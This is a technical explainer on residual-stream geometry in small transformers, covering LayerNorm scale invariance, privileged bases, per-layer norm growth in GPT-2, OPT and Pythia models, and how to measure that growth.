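# Residual stream geometry in small transformers: norm growth, subspaces and the logit lens

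## The residual stream and the quantities measured on it

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model holds a vector of d numbers for each token position in its input, and each layer adds another vector to it. This running total is the residual stream, and its value after the last layer determines the prediction. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768.

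Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this description of the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, though they do not claim that all of the mathematics is new. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which layers pass information to one another. Many researchers had called the stream's vectors "embeddings", but Elhage and colleagues avoid that name because the stream at one position often also carries information about other tokens.

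Researchers measure the length of the residual stream vector at each layer, the directions the layers use, and the predictions they get by applying the model's output layer early (the logit lens).

### One token's path through the model

Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token. The model looks up that token's entry in an embedding matrix, which yields d learned numbers. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector for the position. The sum, h₀, is the stream before the first layer. A block, meaning one transformer layer, then updates the stream twice:

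h ← h + attention(LayerNorm(h))

h ← h + MLP(LayerNorm(h))

The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions, here perhaps from "France". It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head reads a short vector from every position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of them, and maps the average back to d numbers. The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix to get, usually, 4d numbers (the neurons), passes each through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d numbers. LayerNorm rescales the copy of the stream that a sublayer reads; its formula follows below. After the last block comes the output step:

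logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h), probabilities = softmax(logits)

The unembedding matrix W_U produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that they add up to 1.

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares this arrangement, the pre-LN transformer, with the original post-LN design, in which h ← LayerNorm(h + attention(h)). Post-LN normalises the stream itself after every sublayer and is harder to train. On a German–English translation task, the post-LN model scored 8.45 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) when training started at the full learning rate, and about 34 when the rate increased gradually. Pre-LN models did not need the gradual increase. Most of the small models discussed here are pre-LN, but the published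 checkpoint of OPT 350M, which belongs to one of the same model families, puts LayerNorm after the attention block (*Quantizable Transformers*, 2023).

Since every update is an addition, the final stream of a model with L blocks is a plain sum:

h_final = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here a and m are the vectors that the attention and MLP sublayers add to the residual stream, called their writes. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, so the sum has 25 terms. The attention writes can be split further by head. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual method of joining the outputs of all heads and multiplying by one large matrix is equivalent to letting each head add its own vector. With 12 heads per block, the sum then has 157 terms, not counting bias vectors.

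Elhage and colleagues speak of the stream's "deeply linear structure", and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to the phrase. If an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream after block 3, every later block reads a different input and writes a different output, so the final stream is not the old one plus v. The note adds that even a network without residual connections is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. The objection is right about interventions, but within a single run the 25 terms still add up exactly to the final stream, and we can measure each term's size and direction.

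### Five measures

- The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Some papers give the root mean square instead, which is the norm divided by √d.
- Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length: the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96; for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 between two writes is far from chance.
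- A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few fixed directions by scaling and adding. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane that contains (2, 5, 0) but not (2, 5, 1). A head in GPT-2 small writes through 64 directions, so all its writes stay within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768. Singular value decomposition, a way of factoring a matrix into directions and strengths, finds such subspaces.
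- A logit is a token's score before softmax. With two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same, since only differences count.
- The KL divergence measures how far a distribution Q lies from a reference distribution P, as the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over all tokens. For P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.51 nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. With P and Q exchanged it is 0.37, so the order matters.

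### LayerNorm and the length of the stream

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation for neural networks in general. Applied to a stream vector x with d coordinates, it reads:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

μ is the mean of the coordinates and σ their standard deviation. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, drops the mean:

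RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Zhang and Sennrich suspected that the rescaling is useful and that the centring contributes little. Their models with RMSNorm performed about as well as those with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster.

Both operations discard the length of their input. If x is multiplied by a positive constant c, the mean becomes cμ and the standard deviation becomes cσ, so c cancels from the fraction. For example, the vector (2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9) has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, so LayerNorm with γ = 1 and β = 0 turns it into (−1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 1, 2). Ten times the vector has mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and the result is the same. In practice the cancellation is not quite exact, because software divides by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling the input by c has the same effect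 as replacing ε by ε/c², which matters only for very short vectors. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the output always has norm √d, about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that with learned values of γ and β, the output lies on an ellipsoid.

A pre-LN transformer applies this normalisation to a copy of the residual stream. Each sublayer reads the normalised copy and adds its write to the unnormalised original. A write can therefore increase or decrease the stream's norm, and nothing in the forward pass returns the norm to a set value. Training alone does not keep it steady either. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the norm of the final layer's activations spiked when the loss diverged during the training of OPT 175B, the largest model in a family from Meta AI. They chose restart points after which the norm drifted down again.

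Because of scale invariance, a difference in norm between two models, such as 300 in one and 3,000 in the other, means little. If the embeddings and every write in a pre-LN model are multiplied by ten, the whole stream becomes ten times as long, but every sublayer still receives the same input after LayerNorm. The predictions stay the same (a model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding also needs a matching change in its final LayerNorm). Ratios within one model are meaningful, such as the ratio between the norms at an early and a late layer, or between the norms of a write and the stream it joins. The invariance covers only the scale of the stream. Ba and colleagues point out that a network which normalises the input before the weights, as pre-LN transformers do, remains sensitive to the scale of the weights. For example, doubling a sublayer's output matrix doubles its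 write.

Length matters at the output too, because the final LayerNorm divides all the writes by one shared number. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats that number as a given scale factor and splits the logits into one contribution per term of the sum. The split is exact for a given input, but the factor depends on all the terms together. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0), the normaliser is RMSNorm, and the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. A write of (0, 0, 12) then adds nothing directly to any logit, but it raises the norm from 5 to 13. Every logit shrinks to 5/13 of its former value, so the model's prediction becomes less confident while the ranking of tokens stays the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes neurons in GPT-2 models that work this way and calls them entropy neurons.

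This coupling complicates interpretation, and some researchers have tried to remove it. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm from each of the GPT-2 models, and that doing so raised the loss of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) by only 0.03. Researchers can use such models to check whether a result depends on LayerNorm.

### Why the axes need not mean anything

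A stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect that no single coordinate has a meaning of its own. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R, and build the inverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it, the stream vector h becomes Rh. Its coordinates change, but each read undoes the rotation, so the model's output is the same. This change preserves norms, cosines and the dimensions of subspaces, but not the values of individual coordinates. In two dimensions, for example, a rotation can turn (3, 4) into (5, 0), which changes both coordinates and leaves the norm at 5.

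LayerNorm slightly weakens the argument because two of its steps depend on particular axes. Subtracting the mean removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), and the gain scales each axis separately. But both steps are fixed linear maps, which Elhage and colleagues fold into the neighbouring weight matrices, leaving only the division by a length.

Training does more to make the residual stream's axes non-arbitrary. Adam, the optimiser used to train both OPT and Pythia, rescales each weight's update separately, which favours the axes along which the weights are stored. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters. A few coordinates of its stream vectors, the outlier dimensions, were far larger than the rest, whereas with arbitrary axes the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution. The pattern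 persisted in a model trained with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates, which rules out LayerNorm as the cause. Randomly rotating that trained model changed its loss, about 3.02 nats, by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, so rounding errors in the forward pass do not explain the pattern either.

That left Adam as the most likely cause, but the 2023 work did not settle the question. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* then showed that models trained with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale each weight separately, have no preferred axes. The rotation argument thus holds for what the architecture can compute, but it does not describe how a model trained with Adam arranges information in the residual stream, so individual coordinates in such a model are worth examining.

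### The small models

Most of the measurements come from a few models with publicly available weights. OPT 125M is the smallest OPT model. Distilgpt2 is a smaller model that Hugging Face trained to imitate GPT-2 small. It has half as many blocks and predicts text less well. Its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, lists a perplexity (lower is better) of 21.1 on a Wikipedia test set, compared with 16.3 for GPT-2 small. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the Pythia models, described in *Pythia* (2023), for research on how models develop during training. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues have no MLPs.

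| Model | Parameters | Blocks | d | Heads per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| distilgpt2 | 82 million | 6 | 768 | 12 |
| OPT 125M | 125 million | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| Pythia 70M | 70 million | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| Pythia 160M | 160 million | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Toy models of Elhage and colleagues | not given | 0 to 2 | typically 768 | typically 12 |

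Total parameter counts are slightly misleading for models this small because they include the embeddings. OPT 125M and Pythia 160M both have about 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. Pythia uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, and in Pythia 70M these two matrices hold more than two thirds of the parameters.

Pythia also departs from the two-step update. Its attention and MLP sublayers read the same stream in parallel, and both writes arrive together:

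h ← h + attention(LayerNorm(h)) + MLP(LayerNorm(h))

The sum of writes has the same form, but the stream has no state between the two sublayers to measure. Position information enters through the attention computation, so the starting vector h₀ is only the token embedding.

Small models are convenient because a researcher can look at everything. The full history of one token in GPT-2 small, from the embedding through all 24 writes, is 25 vectors of 768 numbers, or 19,200 numbers. Training a small model from scratch also takes little compute. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reproduced the outlier dimensions in a model of 12 million parameters that took less than 15 minutes to train on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on public data in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each, so anyone can study training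 by measuring the stream at steps such as 1, 512 or 100,000 without training a model themselves.

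## How the length of the stream changes from layer to layer

When a sublayer adds a write u to the stream h, the new norm follows from expanding a square:

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2h·u + |u|²

The bars stand for the norm. The middle term depends on direction. It is positive if the write points partly along the stream, zero if the two are orthogonal (at right angles), and negative if the write points partly against the stream. Let r be the norm of the write divided by the norm of the stream, and c the cosine between them. Dividing by |h|² then gives the growth factor g, the new norm over the old:

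g² = 1 + 2rc + r²

The stream (3, 4, 0) has norm 5, so a write of norm 1.5 gives r = 0.3. The orthogonal write (0, 0, 1.5) raises the norm to 5.22, a gain of 4.4%. The write (0.9, 1.2, 0) has the same length but points along the stream, so it raises the norm to 6.5, a gain of 30%. The opposite write, (-0.9, -1.2, 0), lowers the norm to 3.5.

Solving for the relative size of the write that produces a given growth factor g gives r = −c + √(c² + g² − 1). The table lists r for growth factors of 1.045 and 1.111, which both appear again below.

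| Cosine between write and stream | Write needed for g = 1.045 | Write needed for g = 1.111 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.42 of the stream's norm | 0.59 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 (aligned) | 0.045 | 0.111 |

Even small cosines matter, because the middle term exceeds |u|² once c is greater than r/2. For a write one tenth as long as the stream, that threshold is 0.05, and two random directions in 768 dimensions often have a cosine close to that. The norm falls only if c is below −r/2, so a write with r = 0.3 needs a cosine below −0.15 to shorten the stream.

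The identity also implies that if all writes have the same length and are orthogonal to the stream, each adds the same amount to the squared norm, so the norm grows like the square root of the number of writes. If they have the same length but point along the stream, the norm grows linearly. If r and c stay constant, the writes lengthen at the same rate as the stream, and the norm grows exponentially, by the same factor g at every block.

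In a pre-LN transformer, a longer stream does not automatically make the sublayers' outputs longer, because each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) expresses this relationship as a growth exponent for the sublayers. The exponent is 0 for the ordinary 124-million-parameter GPT-2, where output length does not grow with stream length, and 1 for a version without LayerNorm, where it grows in proportion. Exponential growth in a pre-LN model must therefore come from the later layers' weights or from what the stream contains.

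### Growth across model families

The best-known estimate of norm growth, a factor of about 1.045 per block, dates from 2023 and is for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and a stream of 1,600 coordinates. It is an average over several dozen prompts, most of them written by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training text and a few written by hand. The average excludes the first position, which holds an end-of-text marker and whose norm changes differently across layers. The growth factor is high in the first blocks but soon drops to a steady level just above 1. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grows almost exponentially. A factor of 1.045 per block over those 36 steps multiplies the norm by about 4.9.

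The same 2023 measurements cover several model families and show long stretches of roughly exponential growth in GPT-2 and OPT models. In distilgpt2 and GPT-2 small, the growth factor rises with depth, so the norm grows faster than exponentially. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates is about 2 after the first block and nearly 16 after the last. Multiplying these by √768 gives norms of roughly 55 and 440. The average growth factor over those eleven steps is about 1.21 per block, well above that of GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many blocks.

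GPT-Neo and Pythia, both from EleutherAI, are less uniform, and in some of these models the norm falls in later layers. By the identity, the writes in those layers must have a cosine with the stream below −r/2, so they cancel part of what earlier layers wrote. This is surprising in a pre-LN model, because a sublayer would have to recover the stream's original length from its normalized input to remove a component exactly.

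The GPT-2 XL data also show that the writes point partly along the existing stream. If each sublayer's output were uncorrelated with the stream it joins, their squared lengths would add, and if it were exactly proportional to the stream, the lengths themselves would add. The observed norm lies between these two predictions, far above the first. A block therefore achieves its 4.5% growth with a combined write shorter than 0.30 times the stream's length, the size an orthogonal write would need.

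Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, used a different method to find correlated writes in a wider set of models. They compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of texts. They then computed an effective depth from the scores for all pairs of layers, which is 1 if all L layers are alike and L if they are all unrelated. A stream that accumulates equally large, uncorrelated writes has an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), or 1.85 for 12 blocks, because each state contains all the earlier ones. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this value, including the five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B, which were 23% to 28% below it.

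Unequal write sizes could have caused the shortfall, so Gahtan and colleagues recomputed the reference with the sizes they had measured. All sixteen models were still below it. When they also included the measured similarity between writes, the shortfall disappeared, and the real streams were slightly to considerably more varied than the reference. This supports the finding from GPT-2 XL but does not replace it, because CKA ignores rotations. Two layers' writes can score as similar without pointing the same way, and the score does not determine the sign of h·u.

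### Larger models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern models of several billion parameters. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit arithmetic and read the stream after the block, at the equals sign that ends each prompt. The mean norm grows 3.1 times from layer 4 to layer 24 of GPT-J 6B. From layer 4 to layer 28, it grows 8.8 times in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 times in Pythia 6.9B. The average growth factors per block are therefore 1.058, 1.095 and 1.056, respectively. The GPT-J and Pythia factors are close to the 1.045 of GPT-2 XL, although they describe a single token in one narrow kind of prompt.

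The growth may be spread unevenly over the layers, which an average factor doesn't show. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B, recording the stream before each attention and MLP sublayer. The activations grow over the layers, and the steps between successive states lengthen most steeply in the final third. The cosine between successive states also rises with depth.

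That last result may look like evidence that late writes are small, but it need not be. An orthogonal write with r = 0.30 still leaves a cosine of 0.96 between the old stream and the new one. To recover the write we need both the cosine between successive states, cos θ, and the growth factor:

r² = 1 + g² − 2g·cos θ

If a layer multiplies the stream's norm by g = 1.045 and the streams before and after the layer have a cosine similarity of cos θ = 0.99, the layer's write has 0.15 times the norm of the incoming stream and a cosine similarity of 0.23 with it. With the same g and cos θ = 1, the write points in the same direction as the incoming stream and has 0.045 times its norm.

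*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) directly measures the size of each layer's write relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, where the write is the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. This relative size drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays small until the last few layers. A write cannot raise the norm by more than its own length, so g − 1 is at most r. The 70B model's stream can therefore grow only slowly per layer through most of the network's second half, and no single growth factor describes the whole network.

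### Two figures for GPT-2 small that do not multiply out

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, report a total growth factor of 4.3 for GPT-2 small and a factor of 1.111 per layer. But a factor of 1.111 compounded over 12 blocks gives 3.54, and reaching 4.3 would take nearly 14 blocks. The mismatch is much larger in the other two models they tested.

| Model | Blocks | Total growth | Stated growth per layer | Average if the total covers all blocks | Average if it covers the middle half |
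|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 4.3 | 1.111 | 1.129 | 1.275 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 1.5 | 1.077 | 1.016 | 1.032 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4.4 | 1.326 | 1.042 | 1.086 |

We calculated the last two columns from two possible interpretations of the total. Neither interpretation gives the stated factors. For Qwen3-8B-Base, growth by a factor of 1.326 at each of 36 blocks would make the stream about 26,000 times longer.

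The total growth and the per-layer factor measure different things. Dhor and Chen describe the total as growth "across the analysed range", but don't name the range's first and last layers. Their experiments sample the stream at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, on Wikipedia text cut into sequences of 128 tokens. They fit a separate linear model to the step across each analysed layer and take their headline numbers from the middle layer. They quote the per-layer factor as a check on one of these fits. When the inputs include the logarithm of the norm, the fitted model for GPT-2 small has a mode that expands by a factor of 1.137 per step, which they compare with the measured factor of 1.111.

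So 1.111 is most likely the growth across one block in the middle of the network, which would make the numbers compatible. One middle block of Qwen3-8B-Base lengthens the stream by a third, while the average block adds between 4% and 9%. In GPT-2 small the middle block adds less than the average, which fits the 2023 curve if growth is faster towards the end. We can't apply either figure as a rate to all 12 blocks.

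### Why twelve blocks say little about the growth law

Suppose we know only the norm at the start and at the end of a 12-block model. Three quite different rules give almost the same answer, if we set the starting norm to 1 and count one write per block:

| Rule | Start | After 3 blocks | After 6 | After 9 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: growth by 1.111 per block | 1 | 1.37 | 1.88 | 2.58 | 3.54 |
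| Square root: orthogonal writes of norm 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 3.61 |
| Linear: aligned writes of norm 0.21 | 1 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 2.89 | 3.52 |

For GPT-2 small, the exponential and square-root rules differ by 41% in the middle of the model but by only 2% at the end, which is less than a change of prompts could plausibly cause. The growth factors of single blocks separate the rules even better. Under the exponential rule, the factor is 1.111 at every block, while under the square-root rule it falls from 1.41 at the first block to 1.04 at the last. Reporting the norm at every block is therefore enough to distinguish the rules, but reporting only total growth is not, however precise the figure.

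The exponential and square-root rules are much easier to tell apart in a deeper model. Over the 48 blocks of GPT-2 XL, the norm would grow by a factor of 156 under the exponential rule and 7 under the square-root rule. We can also set aside the first 5 blocks and the last 7 and still fit a line through 36 steps. Setting aside the same share of GPT-2 small leaves 9 steps, over which growth of 1.111 times per step multiplies the norm by only 2.6. Many smooth curves look nearly straight on a logarithmic scale over so short a range. Even fewer steps remain in distilgpt2, which has 6 blocks.

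The upward bend in GPT-2 small is evidence against the square-root rule, which bends the other way, but it doesn't establish a different growth law. A steady exponential with one or two unusually large writes near the end would produce a similar bend, and the two are hard to tell apart with only 12 points.

### How to measure growth

Much of the disagreement between published growth figures can come from choices unrelated to the models. A usable figure needs the following details.

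- The point in the block. GPT-2 small has 25 states if we read the stream after every sublayer, but 13 if we read it once per block. A growth of 1.045 per block is only 1.022 per sublayer. A reading after the final LayerNorm does not belong in the series, because that step resets the length.
- The first and last layer. Without them, nobody can convert a total into a factor per block or compare two models of different depth.
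- The mean of the coordinates. TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, rewrites the weights by default so that every stream vector has mean zero. The model's predictions stay the same, but the norm can come out smaller than with the original weights. Only for mean-zero vectors is the norm exactly √d times the standard deviation.
- The excluded tokens. The first token can have an enormous norm, and padding tokens can also follow a course of their own. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues found a first-token norm that peaks at 310 times the usual size, at layer 2. In a sequence of 128 tokens, that one token would multiply the mean norm by 3.4 and create an apparent burst of growth followed by a decline.
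- The way of averaging. Suppose one token's norm goes from 10 to 20 and another's from 100 to 110. The mean norm grows by a factor of 1.18, the mean of the two growth factors is 1.55, and their geometric mean is 1.48. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean, which has the advantage that the factors of successive blocks multiply to the total.
- The scale of the plot. On a logarithmic axis a constant growth factor gives a straight line, and a changing factor shows up as a bend. On a linear axis almost any accelerating curve looks exponential.

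The growth curve also depends on the text. Even in the same model, the norm at the equals sign of an arithmetic problem may grow differently from the average norm over Wikipedia passages. Researchers can show how much the norm varies by plotting the spread across tokens together with the mean.

### Growth over depth and growth over training

All the figures so far compare layers within one trained model. The norm at a fixed layer can also change during training, and writers often call both kinds of change "growth". The norm spikes in OPT 175B, for example, occurred during training.

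Growth in the norm over training and growth over depth can be independent. Suppose a model's residual stream norm rises from 10 at the first block to 40 at the last after 1,000 training steps, and from 30 to 120 after 100,000 steps. The norm has tripled over training at both layers, but it grows fourfold over depth both times. Because of LayerNorm, the tripling alone does not change what the sublayers read. If the last norm had instead risen to 240, the growth over depth would have doubled to eightfold, and early writes would make up a smaller share of the final stream.

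Training changes the profile over depth, at least for quantities related to the norm. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) follows eight checkpoints of Pythia 1B and tracks the smallest singular value of the stream, which measures how strongly the stream varies in its weakest direction. At the start of training, this value is about 12 times as large at the last block as at the embedding. The ratio peaks at about 299 at step 50,000 and settles near 206 by the end. A uniform rescaling of the stream would have left the ratio unchanged. But the norm depends mostly on the strongest directions, so we can't infer from these ratios how much the norm itself grew.

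The effective depth that Gahtan and colleagues measured also changes with training, in a way that depends on the model family. In Pythia 1.4B, it was 44% below the reference for uncorrelated writes after 2 billion training tokens and 26% below after 300 billion. In three OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, it was already 40% to 41% below the reference at the first checkpoints after initialisation, and it stayed close to that level through 5 trillion tokens. CKA ignores overall scale as well as rotation, so these results describe how similar the layers are, not the length of the stream.

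One could test norm growth directly by running a fixed set of prompts through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 160M. Measuring each token's norm at the embedding and after each of the 12 layers, then averaging over tokens, would give 13 mean norms per checkpoint, or 2,002 in total. These would show how the norm grows with depth and over training.

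## Why the norm grows, and what growth does to earlier and later layers

In an untrained pre-LN transformer, the norm of the residual stream grows slowly. Each sublayer applies random weights of the same scale to an input of the same norm, so all writes have about the same norm. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that the variance of the stream's coordinates then grows linearly with the number of blocks, so the norm grows with the square root of that number.

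Training changes how the variance grows over depth. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked a pre-LN model with 1.5 billion parameters from initialisation through its first 6.3 billion training tokens, and saw the growth go from linear to exponential. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in LLaMA-130M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. After about 2,000 training steps, the variance in its deep layers began to climb, eventually reaching 175 in the last layer, while the variance in its early layers stayed fairly level.

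### Two explanations tested in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, the sublayers' outputs grow about as fast as the residual stream, although the attention outputs fall behind from about layer 30. The stream's length can't directly cause this growth, because LayerNorm removes it from what the sublayers read. The researchers who measured the growth factor of 1.045 in 2023 considered two explanations. Later layers may have larger weights, which turn an input of the same length into a longer output, or the stream may acquire properties with depth that survive normalisation and lead to longer outputs.

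A small example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose an MLP has two neurons that write orthogonal vectors of length 1, each whenever its own input coordinate exceeds 0.5. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have norm 1, but the first activates one neuron and the second activates both, so the outputs have norms of 1 and 1.41. If deeper streams carry more features at once, the outputs get longer even with the same weights.

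Random inputs can partly distinguish between the two explanations. If every layer receives the same kind of random vector and the outputs still grow with depth, the weights are enough to cause growth. If the outputs don't grow, we learn little, because random vectors may lack the properties that matter.

For attention, the researchers estimated output size from the weights alone. Each head applies a value matrix to what it reads and an output matrix to what it writes. The researchers multiplied these two matrices for each of the 25 heads in every layer and took the Frobenius norm of the product, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For random inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared length of the output equals the squared Frobenius norm. The norms grew roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the real attention outputs,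 which supports the first explanation.

However, the sizes don't match. When the researchers applied all 25 products to a random vector and added the results, the sum was about five times as long as the real attention output. Their calculation left out attention's averaging over positions, which could explain part of the gap. An equal average of n unrelated vectors of the same length is shorter than each one by a factor of √n, so averaging over 25 positions would be enough to shrink the output fivefold. Heads that attend mostly to the first token would also write less if that token's value vector is short. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

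The MLPs were tested directly, with random vectors of mean 0 and variance 1 as input. From layer 30 to layer 43, the norms of the outputs grew exponentially at the same rate as those of the real outputs, so larger weights could explain the growth there. But the norms were again far larger than the real ones, and none of the MLP's two weight matrices and two bias vectors grew at the expected rate when measured alone.

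GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, partly explains why the norm grows. GELU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero, so a neuron counts as active if its input is positive. The share of active neurons rises exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20. This also happens with random inputs, so the rise doesn't depend on what the stream contains.

The share of active neurons is about four times as high for random inputs as for real ones, which explains why random inputs give such long outputs. Without its bias, a neuron would be active on half of all random inputs, since x and −x are equally likely. Far more neurons are inactive on real stream vectors, and the researchers didn't find out which property of those vectors causes this. Neither the analysis of active neurons nor the random-input test covers the range between layers 20 and 30.

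Some of the norm growth may come from the LayerNorm gains. The tests used TransformerLens, which by default multiplies each gain into the matrix that follows it, so what looks like a larger weight may be a larger gain. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) shows that in the GPT-2 family, the weights of the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth, while those of most matrices that read from it stay flat or drop after the first layers. This weight growth is clear in GPT-2 small and medium and much weaker in large and XL. That fits the steeper norm growth in GPT-2 small, but the gains may account for more of the norm growth in XL.

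*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) also favours the gains as the explanation for norm growth, because weight decay, which continually shrinks weights during training, works against large matrices. Many training programs exempt the gains from weight decay. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found that the gains before the MLP grow with depth in 16 pretrained language models from nine families.

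### Overshadowing old content or cancelling it

These tests concern how the writes get longer, but they don't explain why training would favour longer writes. One hypothesis, offered with the 2023 measurements, is that a pre-LN model can overshadow old content more easily than it can cancel it.

To cancel a vector v exactly, a later layer must write −v, but LayerNorm removes v's absolute length from the layer's input. Suppose a head reads a stream of norm 100 that contains a component of length 5, and the head writes −5 along the same direction. For another token, the stream has norm 140 and the component has length 7. The normalised input is the same, so the head again writes −5 and leaves 2 behind. For a token with norm 80 and a component of length 4, the head overshoots by 1. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) makes the more general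 point that a layer's output can match the stream's norm only on average across tokens.

Overshadowing old content doesn't require that precision. If each layer writes slightly larger content than the layer before, all older content becomes a smaller share of the stream. This includes useful content, so some layers would have to amplify whatever later layers still use. That would fit the finding that the vectors layers write in GPT-2 XL point partly in the direction of the existing stream.

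*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* gives a similar account using a simple model. If L layers have each written an independent vector of norm 1, the stream has a norm of about √L, and the next layer must write a vector of that length to overwrite it. Taken literally, this predicts too much growth. An orthogonal write as long as the stream multiplies the norm by 1.41, far more than the average block does in GPT-2 XL or GPT-2 small, so layers overwrite the stream only partially, if at all.

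Models also cancel content, as the falling norms in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models suggest. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured the cosine between each layer's write and the stream on ten maths problems. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then largely negative until the middle of the network, where it abruptly turns positive. Negative values mean the layers partly erase the stream, yet its norm still grows rapidly overall. The measure is crude, because a write that erases one feature while adding several others can have a cosine near zero.

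A four-layer model offers a much more detailed case. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, which has 8 heads per layer and a stream of 512 coordinates. They tracked each head's write with a projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a·b / |b|²

Here b is the head's write and a is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the write is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. For example, if b = (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 3), the ratio is 1. If a later layer adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 4) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

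One head in the first layer stood out. On 300 samples of training data, the median ratio for its write stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 91% of the first-layer head's write. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that write from the input to these six heads' value matrices, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the erasing heads respond to what the first-layer head wrote.

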